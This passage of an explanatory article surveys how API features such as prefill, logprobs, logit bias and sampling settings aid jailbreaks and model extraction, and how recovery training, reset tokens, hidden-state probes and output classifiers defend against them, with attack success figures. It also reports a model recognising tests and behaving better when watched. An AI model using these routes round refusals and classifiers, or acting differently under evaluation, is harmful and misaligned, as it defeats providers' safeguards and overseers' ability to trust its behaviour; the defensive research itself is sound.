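Suppose the prompt asks for a pancake recipe, and the caller adds "Sure, here is a pancake recipe". If "Sure" has a logprob of −3.07 and the remaining tokens add up to −0.93, the total is −4.00, so the model would begin with exactly this sentence about 1.8% of the time. The caller learns this from one request, without the model having to generate the sentence.

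An attacker could use this total to guide a search for jailbreak suffixes, because it is the GCG loss with the sign reversed. Customers also had ordinary uses for it, such as comparing possible answers to a multiple-choice question or testing which wording of a prompt made the right answer more likely.

Echo also made it easier to test whether a model had memorised a text. Memorised text tends to have a low perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative average logprob:

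perplexity = exp(−(sum of logprobs) / (number of tokens))

Repetitive text also has low perplexity, even if the model has never seen it. Nasr and colleagues therefore compared a text's perplexity with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A passage that the model predicts easily but the program can't compress much is more likely to be memorised. With echo, a caller could run this kind of test on any document, such as a page of their own novel, without first getting the model to write it.

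In autumn 2023, OpenAI stopped returning logprobs for the caller's text on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The base models apparently kept the feature. The chat model on Azure had never offered it, since echo and logprobs both caused errors there.

The change made scoring slower but still possible. On a raw endpoint, a caller can send the prompt with the first part of the target sentence, read the logprob of the sentence's next token, add that token and repeat. An 18-token sentence then takes 18 requests instead of one. This works only if every token of the sentence is among the few whose logprobs the API returns. Until March 2024, a caller could use logit bias to raise a missing token into that group.

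### Which endpoints still run in December 2026

OpenAI began to phase out completion models in July 2023. It labelled the Completions API "legacy" and had no plans to release new models publicly for it. By then, chat requests made up 97% of GPT usage on its API. OpenAI made the change mainly because structured prompts gave better results and it wanted to use its computing capacity more efficiently.

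OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the alias "gpt-4-turbo-preview-completions", which suggests that a completions version of GPT-4 Turbo existed. The page has no information on who could use it.

The table gives the end dates for the main models that callers could use without the provider's own chat template.

| Provider | Models | What the caller sent | End of access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | text-davinci-003 and older GPT-3 models | Raw text | 4 January 2024 |
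| Microsoft Azure | ada, babbage, curie and other GPT-3 models | Raw text | 14 June 2024 |
| Anthropic | Claude Instant 1.2 | Text with turn labels | 6 November 2024 |
| Microsoft Azure | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 version | Text with ChatML | February 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2.0 and 2.1 | Text with turn labels | 21 July 2025 |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, babbage-002, davinci-002 | Raw text | 28 September 2026 (scheduled) |

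The Azure date for the GPT-3 models comes from Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*, and the Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and its later edition.

The last row covers all three models that OpenAI's reference page lists for the completion endpoint. By November 2026, OpenAI no longer listed them among models awaiting shutdown, which is consistent with a shutdown on schedule but doesn't confirm it. Customers with their own fine-tuned version of babbage-002 had until 23 October, according to the forum post *Deprecation notice*. The endpoint is not on OpenAI's list of features to be removed, so it may still exist without a public model behind it. OpenAI also says some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

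Similarly, Anthropic's *Create a Text Completion* still documented a deprecated raw completion endpoint in October 2026, with an example that calls the retired Claude 2.1. The page lists current models such as Claude Opus 5.5, but it also warns that future models will not be compatible with the endpoint, so several pages probably share the list.

Claude 3 was already incompatible with text completions on Amazon Bedrock. AWS lists only Claude Instant 1.2, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 as supporting them. In the forum thread *Accessing Amazon Bedrock Claude-3-Haiku and Claude-3-Sonnet models via Lambda Functions*, a developer who tried two Claude 3 models got an error that pointed to the Messages API. Anthropic has since retired the three models on AWS's list from its own API, so its text completions endpoint probably no longer works with any Claude model.

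## Training and filters that let a provider keep these options

When a provider retires an endpoint or rejects prefill, customers who used it for harmless work lose it too. A provider can instead keep the option and make its misuse less likely to succeed. Researchers have tested two main ways of doing this: training the model to recover after a harmful opening, and running classifiers that read the request and the reply and stop the reply if it turns harmful.

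### Training on answers that change course

In the running example, a caller who prefills "Sure" gets a compliant answer 80% of the time. Ordinary safety training does little to lower this rate because it mostly affects the first few tokens of the answer. Recovery training is meant to lower it.

Qi and colleagues made training examples that start to comply and then break off into a refusal. If pancake recipes were forbidden, one might read "Step 1: Whisk the flour I can't help with that." Each example combined a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came first, as usual. Otherwise it followed the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k drawn at random from 1 to 100. Training minimised the average of

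loss = −α · ln P(refusal | request, first k tokens of harmful answer) − (1 − α) · ln P(usual reply | harmless request)

with α = 0.2. The first term scores only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful opening. The second term uses the model's own earlier replies to harmless instructions, to keep it from changing in other ways.

The researchers applied this to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model that had already had safety training, using only 256 harmful requests.

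| Attack | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefill of 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model stayed about as useful. Its win rate against text-davinci-003 on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the longest prefill tested was well within the 100 tokens that the training covered.

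*Any-Depth Alignment* tested longer prefills. It used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make a GPT model write harmful answers, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and cut prefills of different lengths from them. A version of Gemma 2 9B with recovery training refused about 90% of requests after 100 harmful tokens, but only 47% to 61% after 500, depending on the set of requests. The original model refused at most 1.3% after 500 tokens.

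Later training can also erase the gain. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. A provider that offers both prefill and fine-tuning would therefore need to retest models after customers fine-tune them.

### Letting the model retract its opening

A model with recovery training refuses in the middle of a reply, but the caller still sees the harmful beginning. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), Zhang, Chi and colleagues at Meta let the model withdraw that beginning by writing a special reset token and then starting a new reply. The software deletes everything up to the reset token and returns only the new reply.

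The training has two stages. The first minimises

loss = −ln P(reset token, safe reply | request, harmful opening) − ln P(safe reply | request)

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, which shows the model pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. After a harmful opening, the better reply resets and the worse one carries on. After a safe opening, the better reply carries on, and the worse one resets and turns harmful. Compared with the first stage alone, adding this stage raised the share of harmful test requests on which the model reset from 2.4% to 60.6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.2% to 49.9% for Llama 3 8B.

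The table compares these models with versions trained on the same data without resets.

| Attack | Gemma, no resets | Gemma, resets | Llama, no resets | Llama, resets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefill | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| GCG suffix | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| AutoDAN (rewritten jailbreak prompts) | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |

Resets helped most against prefill, where the models reset in more than 90% of replies. They also helped against repeated tries. With ten samples per plain request, Llama gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of requests, down from 66%. Both comparison models were trained from base models with only 1,367 pairs of safety examples, so they were probably easier to attack than a commercial model.

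The method conflicts with API options such as logit bias and structured output. Zhang, Chi and colleagues assume that callers can't type the reset token or change its probability. When they put a logit bias of −20 on the token, the model gave about twice as many unsafe answers. A provider that lets callers set biases down to −100 would have to exempt this token. It would also have to allow the token at every step of a structured output, since a grammar would otherwise exclude it.

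Resets also slow responses. On harmful test requests, users waited about a second longer for the first token they could keep, and the system produced about 12% fewer usable tokens per second. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset. A service that sends each token as soon as the model writes it also couldn't take back text the caller had already received.

Starting over is also wasteful if only one sentence in a long reply is unsafe. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes going back to any point in the reply and replacing only the unsafe part, with a separate setting for each safety policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model outputs the type of violation and then a token that specifies how far to go back, so it doesn't have to repeat the faulty passage.

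### Checking the reply at regular intervals

*Any-Depth Alignment* leaves the weights alone and changes how the software runs the model. It relies on the finding that the tokens of the assistant header make harmful text easier to recognise from the model's hidden states. There are two versions:

- In the rethinking version, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and inserts the assistant header. The model writes up to 20 tokens. If they contain a refusal, the software returns it and ends the reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues.
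- In the probe version, the software inserts the same header but generates nothing. A simple classifier reads the hidden state there and decides whether to stop.

The next table shows the share of requests that each defence refused or blocked when Gemma 2 9B had to continue from 500 harmful tokens. The second collection consists of the 330 instructions that Qi and colleagues used.

| Defence | AdvBench | 330 instructions |
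| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% |
| Rethinking | 90.8% | 79.2% |
| Probe | 100% | 99.7% |
| Separate filter (Llama Guard 4) | 94.6% | 93.0% |

The probe also wrongly flagged just 0.4% of the questions in XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, compared with 6.2% for rethinking. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, even for a 10,000-token reply, while separate filter models took up to half a second. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the probe still stopped more than 99% of replies that began with 100 harmful tokens.

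Rethinking works only as well as the model's own refusals, so it did worse on a DeepSeek model that rarely refused. Both versions check at intervals, so the model can output a few harmful tokens before a check stops the reply.

### What is known about hosted models

Nearly all of these results come from small open-weight models. The main exception is Claude Sonnet 4, which *Any-Depth Alignment* tested while the model still accepted prefill. Claude refused fewer than 25% of AdvBench requests after a prefill of 100 harmful tokens. With rethinking, it refused more than 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. The probe needs a model's hidden states, so the researchers couldn't test it on Claude, but Anthropic could run one.

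Do's much lower attack success rate on the same model, 8.3%, isn't comparable because that test didn't use long passages from harmful answers. *Any-Depth Alignment* also counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens as a failure to refuse, so some of those failures may be replies in which Claude changed the subject or a filter cut the reply off.

The paper calls Claude Sonnet 4 deeply aligned, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic trained it with recovery examples. They also can't repeat the test on newer models, which reject prefill. Anthropic still runs such tests itself, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model resists misuse better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 overall but is slightly more susceptible to prefill. Callers would notice this weakness if Anthropic brought prefill back without another defence.

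### Why an output filter doesn't depend on the opening

A separate classifier scores the model's reply instead of continuing it, so the same text gets the same score whether the model chose the first word, the caller prefilled it, or a schema forced it. An attack that gets past the model's refusal still has to produce harmful text, which the classifier scores.

Anthropic's version is the best documented. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Language models wrote training examples for each category, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak styles.

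The system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. After each token, the reply classifier estimated whether the complete reply would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the service stopped the reply. The system reportedly also counters many-shot jailbreaking and GCG, although neither uses prefill.

They invited 405 people to attack an early version that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with rewards of up to \$15,000. Participants had to find one method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail of an unguarded model. One apparent success came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged a reply, so the protection also depends on the surrounding software stopping flagged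 replies in time.

The early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. A later one blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

### Making the filter cheap enough for all traffic

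A reply can be hard to judge without the request it answers. For example, "Yes, the second one" could refer to a cake or a poison. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the conversation before it.

The final system runs in two stages to save computing power. First, a probe reads hidden states that the model already computes while writing. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. On real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

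A probe that judges unfinished replies has to cope with openings that could go either way. "Sure, here are the steps" can introduce a recipe or a weapon, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. The researchers therefore gave each position in a training example a weight:

weight at t = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ / τ)

Here zₜ is the probe's score at position t, averaged over 16 tokens, and τ controls how much of the weight goes to high scores. With τ = 1 and scores of −4, −4 and 3, the third position gets 99.8% of the weight. Training then does almost nothing to make the probe classify the opening as harmful, and concentrates on the point where the harm appears.

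Testers attacked four systems in turn. In the table, an attack is a serious bypass if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious bypasses / attempts | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
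| Two stages, without probe | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needs, and it flags one request in 2,000. Some of those requests were presumably harmful, so the rate of false refusals is even lower.

The evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker because the counts are small. If the last system were as easy to bypass as the first, testers would have found about 3.7 serious bypasses on average in 198,000 attempts. The chance of finding one or none would be about 12%, assuming that attempts were independent and testers equally skilled. The rewards and some of the questions also changed between tests.

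### Where classifiers fail

Determined experts can still get past these filters. Cunningham and colleagues report that specialists outside the reward programme broke the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. The automated search by Davies and colleagues also broke another version of Anthropic's classifiers.

These tests also covered only weapons of mass destruction, and a classifier trained on that subject isn't trained to block a profane rant, a leaked system prompt or most of the requests in AdvBench. A provider could write a broader constitution, but false refusals would probably rise because the line between harmful and harmless is less clear in many other fields.

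Some misuse produces no harmful text. A caller who combines logit bias with logprobs to recover a model's last layer may receive only single harmless words. A company that collects Claude's answers to train a competing model may ask only ordinary questions. Verified thinking blocks and limits on combining options deal with these problems better than a filter on the reply.

### Who bears the cost

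Removing prefill completely prevents prefill attacks, regardless of the model's training or the classifier's accuracy. Customers who rely on prefill have to rewrite their programs, and some lose a use that has no exact replacement. Attackers can still invent conversation turns and use a schema to force text into the model's output.

The provider pays for recovery training and for testing it on every new model. Customers keep prefill, but some attacks still succeed. A classifier uses the provider's computing power on every request and blocks a few customers' harmless requests. Anthropic charges for replies that Claude's API cuts off partway. In September 2026, it also resumed charging for some refusals that arrive before any output, in three categories where it measures few false positives. Customers can have the API send a refused request to another model.

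Providers can combine recovery training with classifiers. The trained model refuses a wide range of requests, and the classifier covers the few subjects where a single successful attack could do great harm. A caller who still has access to prefill must then overcome both defenses on those subjects.

### What only a hosted service can do

A provider that runs the model can stop a reply partway through. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers among its protections against biological and chemical weapons. Claude Fable 5 probably has them too, since Anthropic's API distinguishes refusals issued before any output from those that interrupt a reply.

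The provider can also act against the account. Banning a company that resold access to thousands of people used to cut off all of them. Since October 2026, such companies have been able to tell Anthropic which customer sent each request, so Anthropic can ban one customer instead of the whole company. An attack that needs many flagged attempts becomes harder if each one brings the attacker closer to a ban, though attackers can open new accounts.

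Finally, a provider can limit a risky option to customers it has checked. Anthropic already does this with whole models. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5.2, but only organisations that pass one of Anthropic's verification programmes can use Mythos. Anthropic also exempts some customers from its classifiers under access controls. It could offer prefill the same way, for example to researchers who want to repeat the Claude Sonnet 4 tests on a newer model. Vetting takes staff time and excludes small customers who can't prove who they are. An attacker who stole a vetted customer's key would also get the same access.

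A developer can't enforce these protections after releasing the weights, because whoever runs the model can switch off the filter, skip the periodic checks and write any opening for its response. Recovery training stays with the weights, but Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break it.

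## What providers have removed, restricted or kept

Anthropic promoted prefill for years and then withdrew it, but never offered logprobs or logit bias. OpenAI refused to offer prefill and still provides logprobs and logit bias on some of its models. The table shows what customers of each company can use as of December 2026.

| Option | Newest Claude models | OpenAI's chat API |
| --- | --- | --- |
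| Prefill | Returns an error | No error, but the model starts a new turn |
| Logprobs | Not offered | Up to 20 tokens per position, on some models |
| Logit bias | Not offered | −100 to 100, on some models |
| Temperature | Default value only | 0 to 2, on some models |

Google has withdrawn logprobs from its Gemini 3 models. All the xAI models that Chauvin and colleagues could access in 2025 still returned them. DeepSeek and Mistral had documented prefill as an ordinary feature by 2025. Both companies publish the weights of many of their models, so removing prefill from their APIs would do little to prevent attacks.

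Services that resell Claude mostly apply Anthropic's restrictions too. Agno had to work around the prefill error on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI as well as on Anthropic's own API. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, the makers of the code editor Cursor traced a failure on Bedrock to a temperature setting their software was still sending.

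OpenRouter ignores a temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic's API returns an error. A researcher who asks for temperature zero through OpenRouter therefore gets replies at the default temperature, with no warning.

### From promoted feature to error message

At the start of 2025, Anthropic was still expanding support for prefill. It recommended the feature in its guide for controlling the format of replies, and on 15 January it made prefill available in requests that use tools. Anthropic first limited prefill in February with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which introduced extended thinking. Customers could not use prefill and extended thinking in the same request.

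Anthropic then built a replacement for the most common use of prefill, getting valid JSON. The new feature, structured outputs, entered public beta in November 2025 and left beta on 29 January 2026 for the three Claude 4.5 models. On 5 February, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, the first model in this series to reject prefill. The timing suggests that Anthropic waited until customers had an alternative, although it doesn't make that connection in its release notes. It covers the end of prefill in one sentence of the Opus 4.6 note and gives no reason.

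Anthropic has not restored prefill since. Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 all reject it. Anthropic extended the change to its line of small, fast models with Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on 7 October 2026.

### Which Claude models still accept prefill

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejects prefill, although Anthropic didn't mention this in the model's release notes. It had announced the end of prefill twelve days earlier, in the release notes for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says in its migration guide that the API returns an error for prefill on Sonnet 4.6 and later models. It also notes in the Sonnet 4.6 system card, the safety report published at launch, that prefill is unavailable on the Claude 4.6 models. A user who reached Sonnet 4.6 through Vertex AI got the same error, according to the forum thread *Bug*.

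Anthropic removed prefill first and control over temperature later, so two models have lost only prefill.

| Model | Launched | Accepts prefill | Accepts a non-default temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | No | Yes |
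| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | No | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October 2026 | No | No |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepted prefill, but Anthropic scheduled its retirement for 30 November 2026. That leaves Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, both more than a year old. Customers who need prefill therefore miss a year of improvements, and they will lose prefill entirely when Anthropic retires these two models.

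### The reasons for dropping prefill

Anthropic has commented on the change in two places, for different readers. Its *Prompting best practices*, written for developers, says that its models are now intelligent enough and follow instructions well enough that most tasks that used prefill no longer need it. This explains why customers can manage without the feature, but not why Anthropic would remove it for those who still want it.

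In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic announces the removal of prefill and calls it "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". It doesn't state outright that misuse led to the decision, but it mentions no other harm. OpenAI's staff have given safety as their reason for never offering prefill, so the two companies appear to agree about the risk.

In the same passage, Anthropic acknowledges that callers can still misuse Opus 4.6 by inventing complete earlier turns, though less easily than with other models. It calls prefill the more powerful of the two techniques, which is consistent with the fact that only prefill lets callers set the first token of the reply.

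Anthropic may also have removed prefill from Opus 4.6 because it conflicts with reasoning, though this is an inference. With that model, Anthropic began to recommend adaptive thinking, in which Claude decides for each request whether to think before it replies. If the caller has already written the start of the reply, there is no place for that thinking. However, Anthropic had previously handled this conflict by blocking prefill only while thinking was on. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 runs without thinking unless the caller asks for it, yet the API rejects a prefill whether thinking is on or off. Reasoning may have made prefill less useful and harder to support, but it didn't require a complete ban.

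There is less reason to suspect that Anthropic was guarding against distillation, which it doesn't mention in either of its comments on prefill. A company that wants to copy Claude needs good answers and, ideally, the reasoning behind them. Prefill didn't work with extended thinking, so it gave no direct access to that reasoning. Anthropic protects the reasoning by other means, such as preserved thinking. Since June 2026, it has also had a separate refusal category, "reasoning_extraction", for requests that break its terms on reverse engineering or duplicating the model's outputs.

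### The end of temperature controls on Claude

Callers could once use temperature, top-k and top-p to adjust how Claude's tokens were drawn. Top-k limits the draw to the k most likely tokens, and top-p limits it to the smallest group of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the running example, a top-k of 1 always produces "Sorry". A top-p of 0.95 keeps "Sorry" and "Sure", which together have a probability of 98.3%, and excludes "Step".

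Anthropic restricted these controls in steps. Claude Opus 4.1, launched in August 2025, accepted a temperature or a top-p value but not both. Since Claude Opus 4.7, the API has returned an error if any of the three settings differs from its default. In August 2026, Anthropic removed the settings from its Python library, so a program that still uses them can fail before it sends a request.

Developers in the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* discussed the change as one of several that break existing programs. Anthropic advises developers to guide the model with prompts instead. It notes that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical replies, but doesn't explain why it removed the settings.

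Safety is one possible reason for taking away callers' control of the temperature, although doing so does nothing to prevent high-temperature attacks. Raising the temperature makes unlikely openings more common, which helps some attacks on open models. But Anthropic's API already capped the temperature at 1, the default, so callers could only lower it. In the running example, lowering it to 0.5 raises the probability of "Sorry" from 93.6% to 99.7%.

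The safety argument for restricting top-p is somewhat better. In May 2025, Anthropic lowered its default from 0.999 to 0.99 to improve answers and reduce errors in tool use. Suppose "Sorry" has a probability of 99.2% and "Sure" has 0.8%. With a top-p of 0.999, "Sure" can still be sampled, and 400 tries have a 96% chance of producing it at least once. With 0.99, "Sorry" alone reaches the limit, so "Sure" is never sampled. At the time, callers could restore the old value. If the newer models have kept the 0.99 default, callers can no longer raise it, which could make repeated tries less effective. Anthropic hasn't given this as a reason for the restriction.

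Another possible reason is watermarking, which marks a model's text so that the developer can later recognise it. Many watermarks work by slightly influencing the random choice between likely tokens, and setting the temperature to zero removes that randomness.

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and extended this to three older models on 3 November. It warned that text from one of them, Sonnet 4.6, might lack the watermark if the caller had changed the temperature, top-p or top-k. Opus 4.7 needed no such warning because it rejects those changes. Anthropic had removed the settings from Opus 4.7 almost seven months before that model's text carried a watermark. It may have done so to protect a future watermark, or for a different reason.

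When Google released Gemini 3, a reasoning model, in November 2025, it advised developers to leave the temperature at 1 because lower values could make the model repeat itself or perform worse on difficult tasks. Google still let callers change the temperature. A similar problem could have led Anthropic to remove the setting.

### Why logprobs fit poorly with reasoning models

OpenAI's chat API returned no logprobs at first, although the older completion endpoint did. OpenAI added them in December 2023, first for five tokens per position and later for 20. Apart from the 2024 change to logit bias, its main restriction since then has been on reasoning models. With the original GPT-5, callers could not get logprobs or change the temperature. With GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, they could do both, but only with reasoning turned off.

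A logprob means less after a model has reasoned, because it depends on the reasoning that came before it. If r stands for one possible course of reasoning, the overall probability of an answer is

P(answer) = Σᵣ P(r) · P(answer | r)

The API could report only the last factor, for the one course of reasoning that the model happened to follow. For the headline about a tennis champion who performs with an orchestra, if the model's reasoning favours "Art" 70% of the time and "Sports" 30% of the time, and the model then gives the favoured label a probability of 99%, the overall probability of "Art" is 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.01, or about 70%. But a customer who sends the request once sees 99% for whichever label comes out, which is correct for that reply but overstates the model's overall confidence in the label.

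This would explain why OpenAI accepted logprobs on GPT-5.2 only when reasoning was turned off. It may also be partly why Google dropped them from Gemini 3, whose models reason before they answer.

Distillation gives providers another motive to withhold logprobs. A company that trains a student model on text alone learns only which token the teacher chose at each position. With logprobs, it also learns how likely the alternatives were, and it can train the student to match those probabilities. In the running example, one request with logprobs shows that "Sure" has a probability of 4.7%. The company would need about 2,000 replies to estimate this probability from text alone with a standard error of a tenth of its value. Logprobs could make copying cheaper, but Google is not known to have given either this motive or the difficulty with reasoning as a reason.

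### What customers lost with prefill

In its advice on moving away from prefill, Anthropic lists five common uses and suggests a replacement for each. The table's last column follows from how prefill works.

| Use of prefill | Suggested replacement | What the caller loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force JSON or a fixed set of labels | Structured outputs, or a tool with a list of allowed values | Little |
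| Skip an introductory sentence | An instruction, or deleting the sentence afterwards | Certainty about the first words |
| Avoid an unnecessary refusal | A clearer request | A way to overrule the model |
| Continue an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes its last words | An exact continuation |
| Keep a role or refresh the context | Reminders in user messages or from tools | Control over the model's own words |

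The third use shows why Anthropic could hardly keep the convenience of prefilling and remove the risk. A caller who prefills an agreeable opening to get past a mistaken refusal does exactly what an attacker does. The API receives the same kind of request in both cases and cannot determine whether the refusal would have been a mistake. Anthropic responds that Claude now makes fewer such mistakes. It reports that Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests less often in its tests than other recent Claude models, not counting blocks by separate filters.

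Continuing an interrupted reply is harder without prefill. Suppose a recipe stops after "Whisk the flour and". With prefill, Claude would continue with a word like "milk". Now the caller has to quote those words in a new message and ask Claude to go on. Claude starts a fresh reply and may repeat the sentence, reword it or add an introduction, so the caller's program has to join the two parts. Anthropic suggests resending the original request if the delay doesn't matter.

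The Claude 4.6 models rejected prefill from launch, but Anthropic didn't remove it from existing models. A program written for Sonnet 4.5 could keep using prefill for almost ten months, until that model's scheduled retirement. ProAndMax, in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, complained that Anthropic had given no deprecation period, but this was true only for developers who wanted to switch to a new model immediately.

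ProAndMax also published a small program that intercepts a prefill and turns it into an instruction to begin the reply with the same text. This gives customers a quick fix for software that uses prefill, but the model may not follow the instruction. The returned reply also includes the opening text, so software that still adds that text itself, as prefill required, would produce it twice.

When a conversation ends with an assistant message and the model doesn't accept prefill, Agno's software instead adds a user message at the end. This prevents the error, but Claude then treats the unfinished text as an earlier turn and starts a new reply. The workaround suits programs whose conversations end with an assistant message by accident.

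The thread *Bug* reports such an accident. The user was working with Antigravity, Google's coding tool, and had not tried to prefill anything. The session ran normally for several turns before failing, after using 130 credits. The user suspected that Antigravity had put an assistant message last when it assembled the history. Older Claude models would have accepted and continued that message, so the mistake might have gone unnoticed.

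### Measuring confidence and repeating experiments

Claude's customers never had logprobs, so they have to measure the model's confidence in other ways. They can send the same question many times and count the answers. If the model chooses a label 90% of the time, 100 replies give an estimate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. This also works with reasoning models, because each reply includes new reasoning, but it costs 100 times as much as one reply. Asking the model to rate its own confidence is cheaper, but Zhang and colleagues got only coarse scores that way.

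Fixed temperatures also make experiments more expensive. Suppose that at the default temperature, a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 test questions correctly. Its score will vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so a researcher needs 25 runs to bring the standard error of the average score down to 1 point. At temperature zero, most answers would stay the same from run to run, even without a guarantee of identical replies.

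Repeated runs at the default temperature show better how the model behaves for ordinary users, who get the same setting. A test at temperature zero can miss a harmful answer that appears in one reply out of fifty. Losing control of the temperature matters more when a researcher changes one detail of a prompt to see whether it affects the answer, because random variation can now hide small effects.

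Retired models are a more serious obstacle to repeating experiments. Once a provider shuts down a model, nobody outside the company can check a published result on it, whatever options the API offers for newer models.

### The case for giving auditors more access

Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors can't examine a model rigorously if they can only send inputs and read outputs. A failure triggered only by an unusual input may never appear in such a test. With the weights, auditors can use gradients to search for that input, examine activations for signs of what information the model encodes, and fine-tune the model to see whether training has removed a dangerous ability or merely hidden it. Other information, such as the training data and the developer's own test results, would also help.

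Prefill and logprobs provide far less than this, but they let outsiders run some of the same tests. Researchers can use a prefill to check whether a model can still refuse after its reply has begun harmfully. Logprobs can show that a harmful opening has become more likely before it appears in any reply. As providers remove these options, outside researchers are left with something closer to the black-box access that Casper and colleagues consider insufficient.

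Anthropic has kept prefill for its own audits, in which another Claude model, the auditor, holds conversations with the new model under test. The auditor can write system prompts and user messages, invent tool results, prefill replies, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. It can also make the underlying model write text in roles other than the assistant's. For Opus 4.6, the auditor carried out about 2,400 investigations, each on a scenario of possible concern.

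Anthropic says prefill offers "modest additional value" in getting the model to describe itself. If that estimate is right, outside auditors without prefill lose little when they study a model's goals or character. They lose much more when they study how well it resists continuing a response that begins harmfully, because they need prefill to supply that beginning.

The removal also affects how Anthropic scores its models. Anthropic tells the model that grades these conversations that Opus 4.6's behavior after a prefill creates no opportunity for real-world misuse, and so shouldn't count towards many of the scores. This makes sense for estimating what customers can do through the API. But a good misuse score doesn't show that Opus 4.6 itself resists prefill, which anyone who stole the weights could use again. Anthropic also told the auditor to use fewer prefills and more invented turns with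 every model, which should reduce the difference in treatment when comparing models.

Some of Anthropic's other tests need access that no API option, including prefill and logprobs, ever gave. Its researchers suppressed the internal representations that Opus 4.6 uses to recognise that it is being tested, then repeated parts of the audit. They concluded that this recognition probably made the model's behaviour look modestly better than it would be in real use.

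Outsiders can run part of the audit with Petri, a modified version of Anthropic's system that the company has released as open source. To compare Sonnet 4.6 with other companies' models, Anthropic ran 362 investigations per model and averaged the scores of three judges from different providers. Outside users of Petri have to rely on invented turns when they test models that reject prefill.

The main argument against wider access is that an API can't separate auditors from attackers if every customer has the same options. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could let auditors work through a specially designed API or on secure premises, under contracts that forbid them to share what they obtain. They don't propose giving everyone the weights, so their argument supports special access for auditors more strongly than it supports prefill for all customers.

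### What researcher access programmes offer

Anthropic says its External Researcher Access Program lets researchers request continued access to some retired models: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. These models all predate the removal of prefill. If the program provides them with their original options, researchers can still repeat some of the published attacks.

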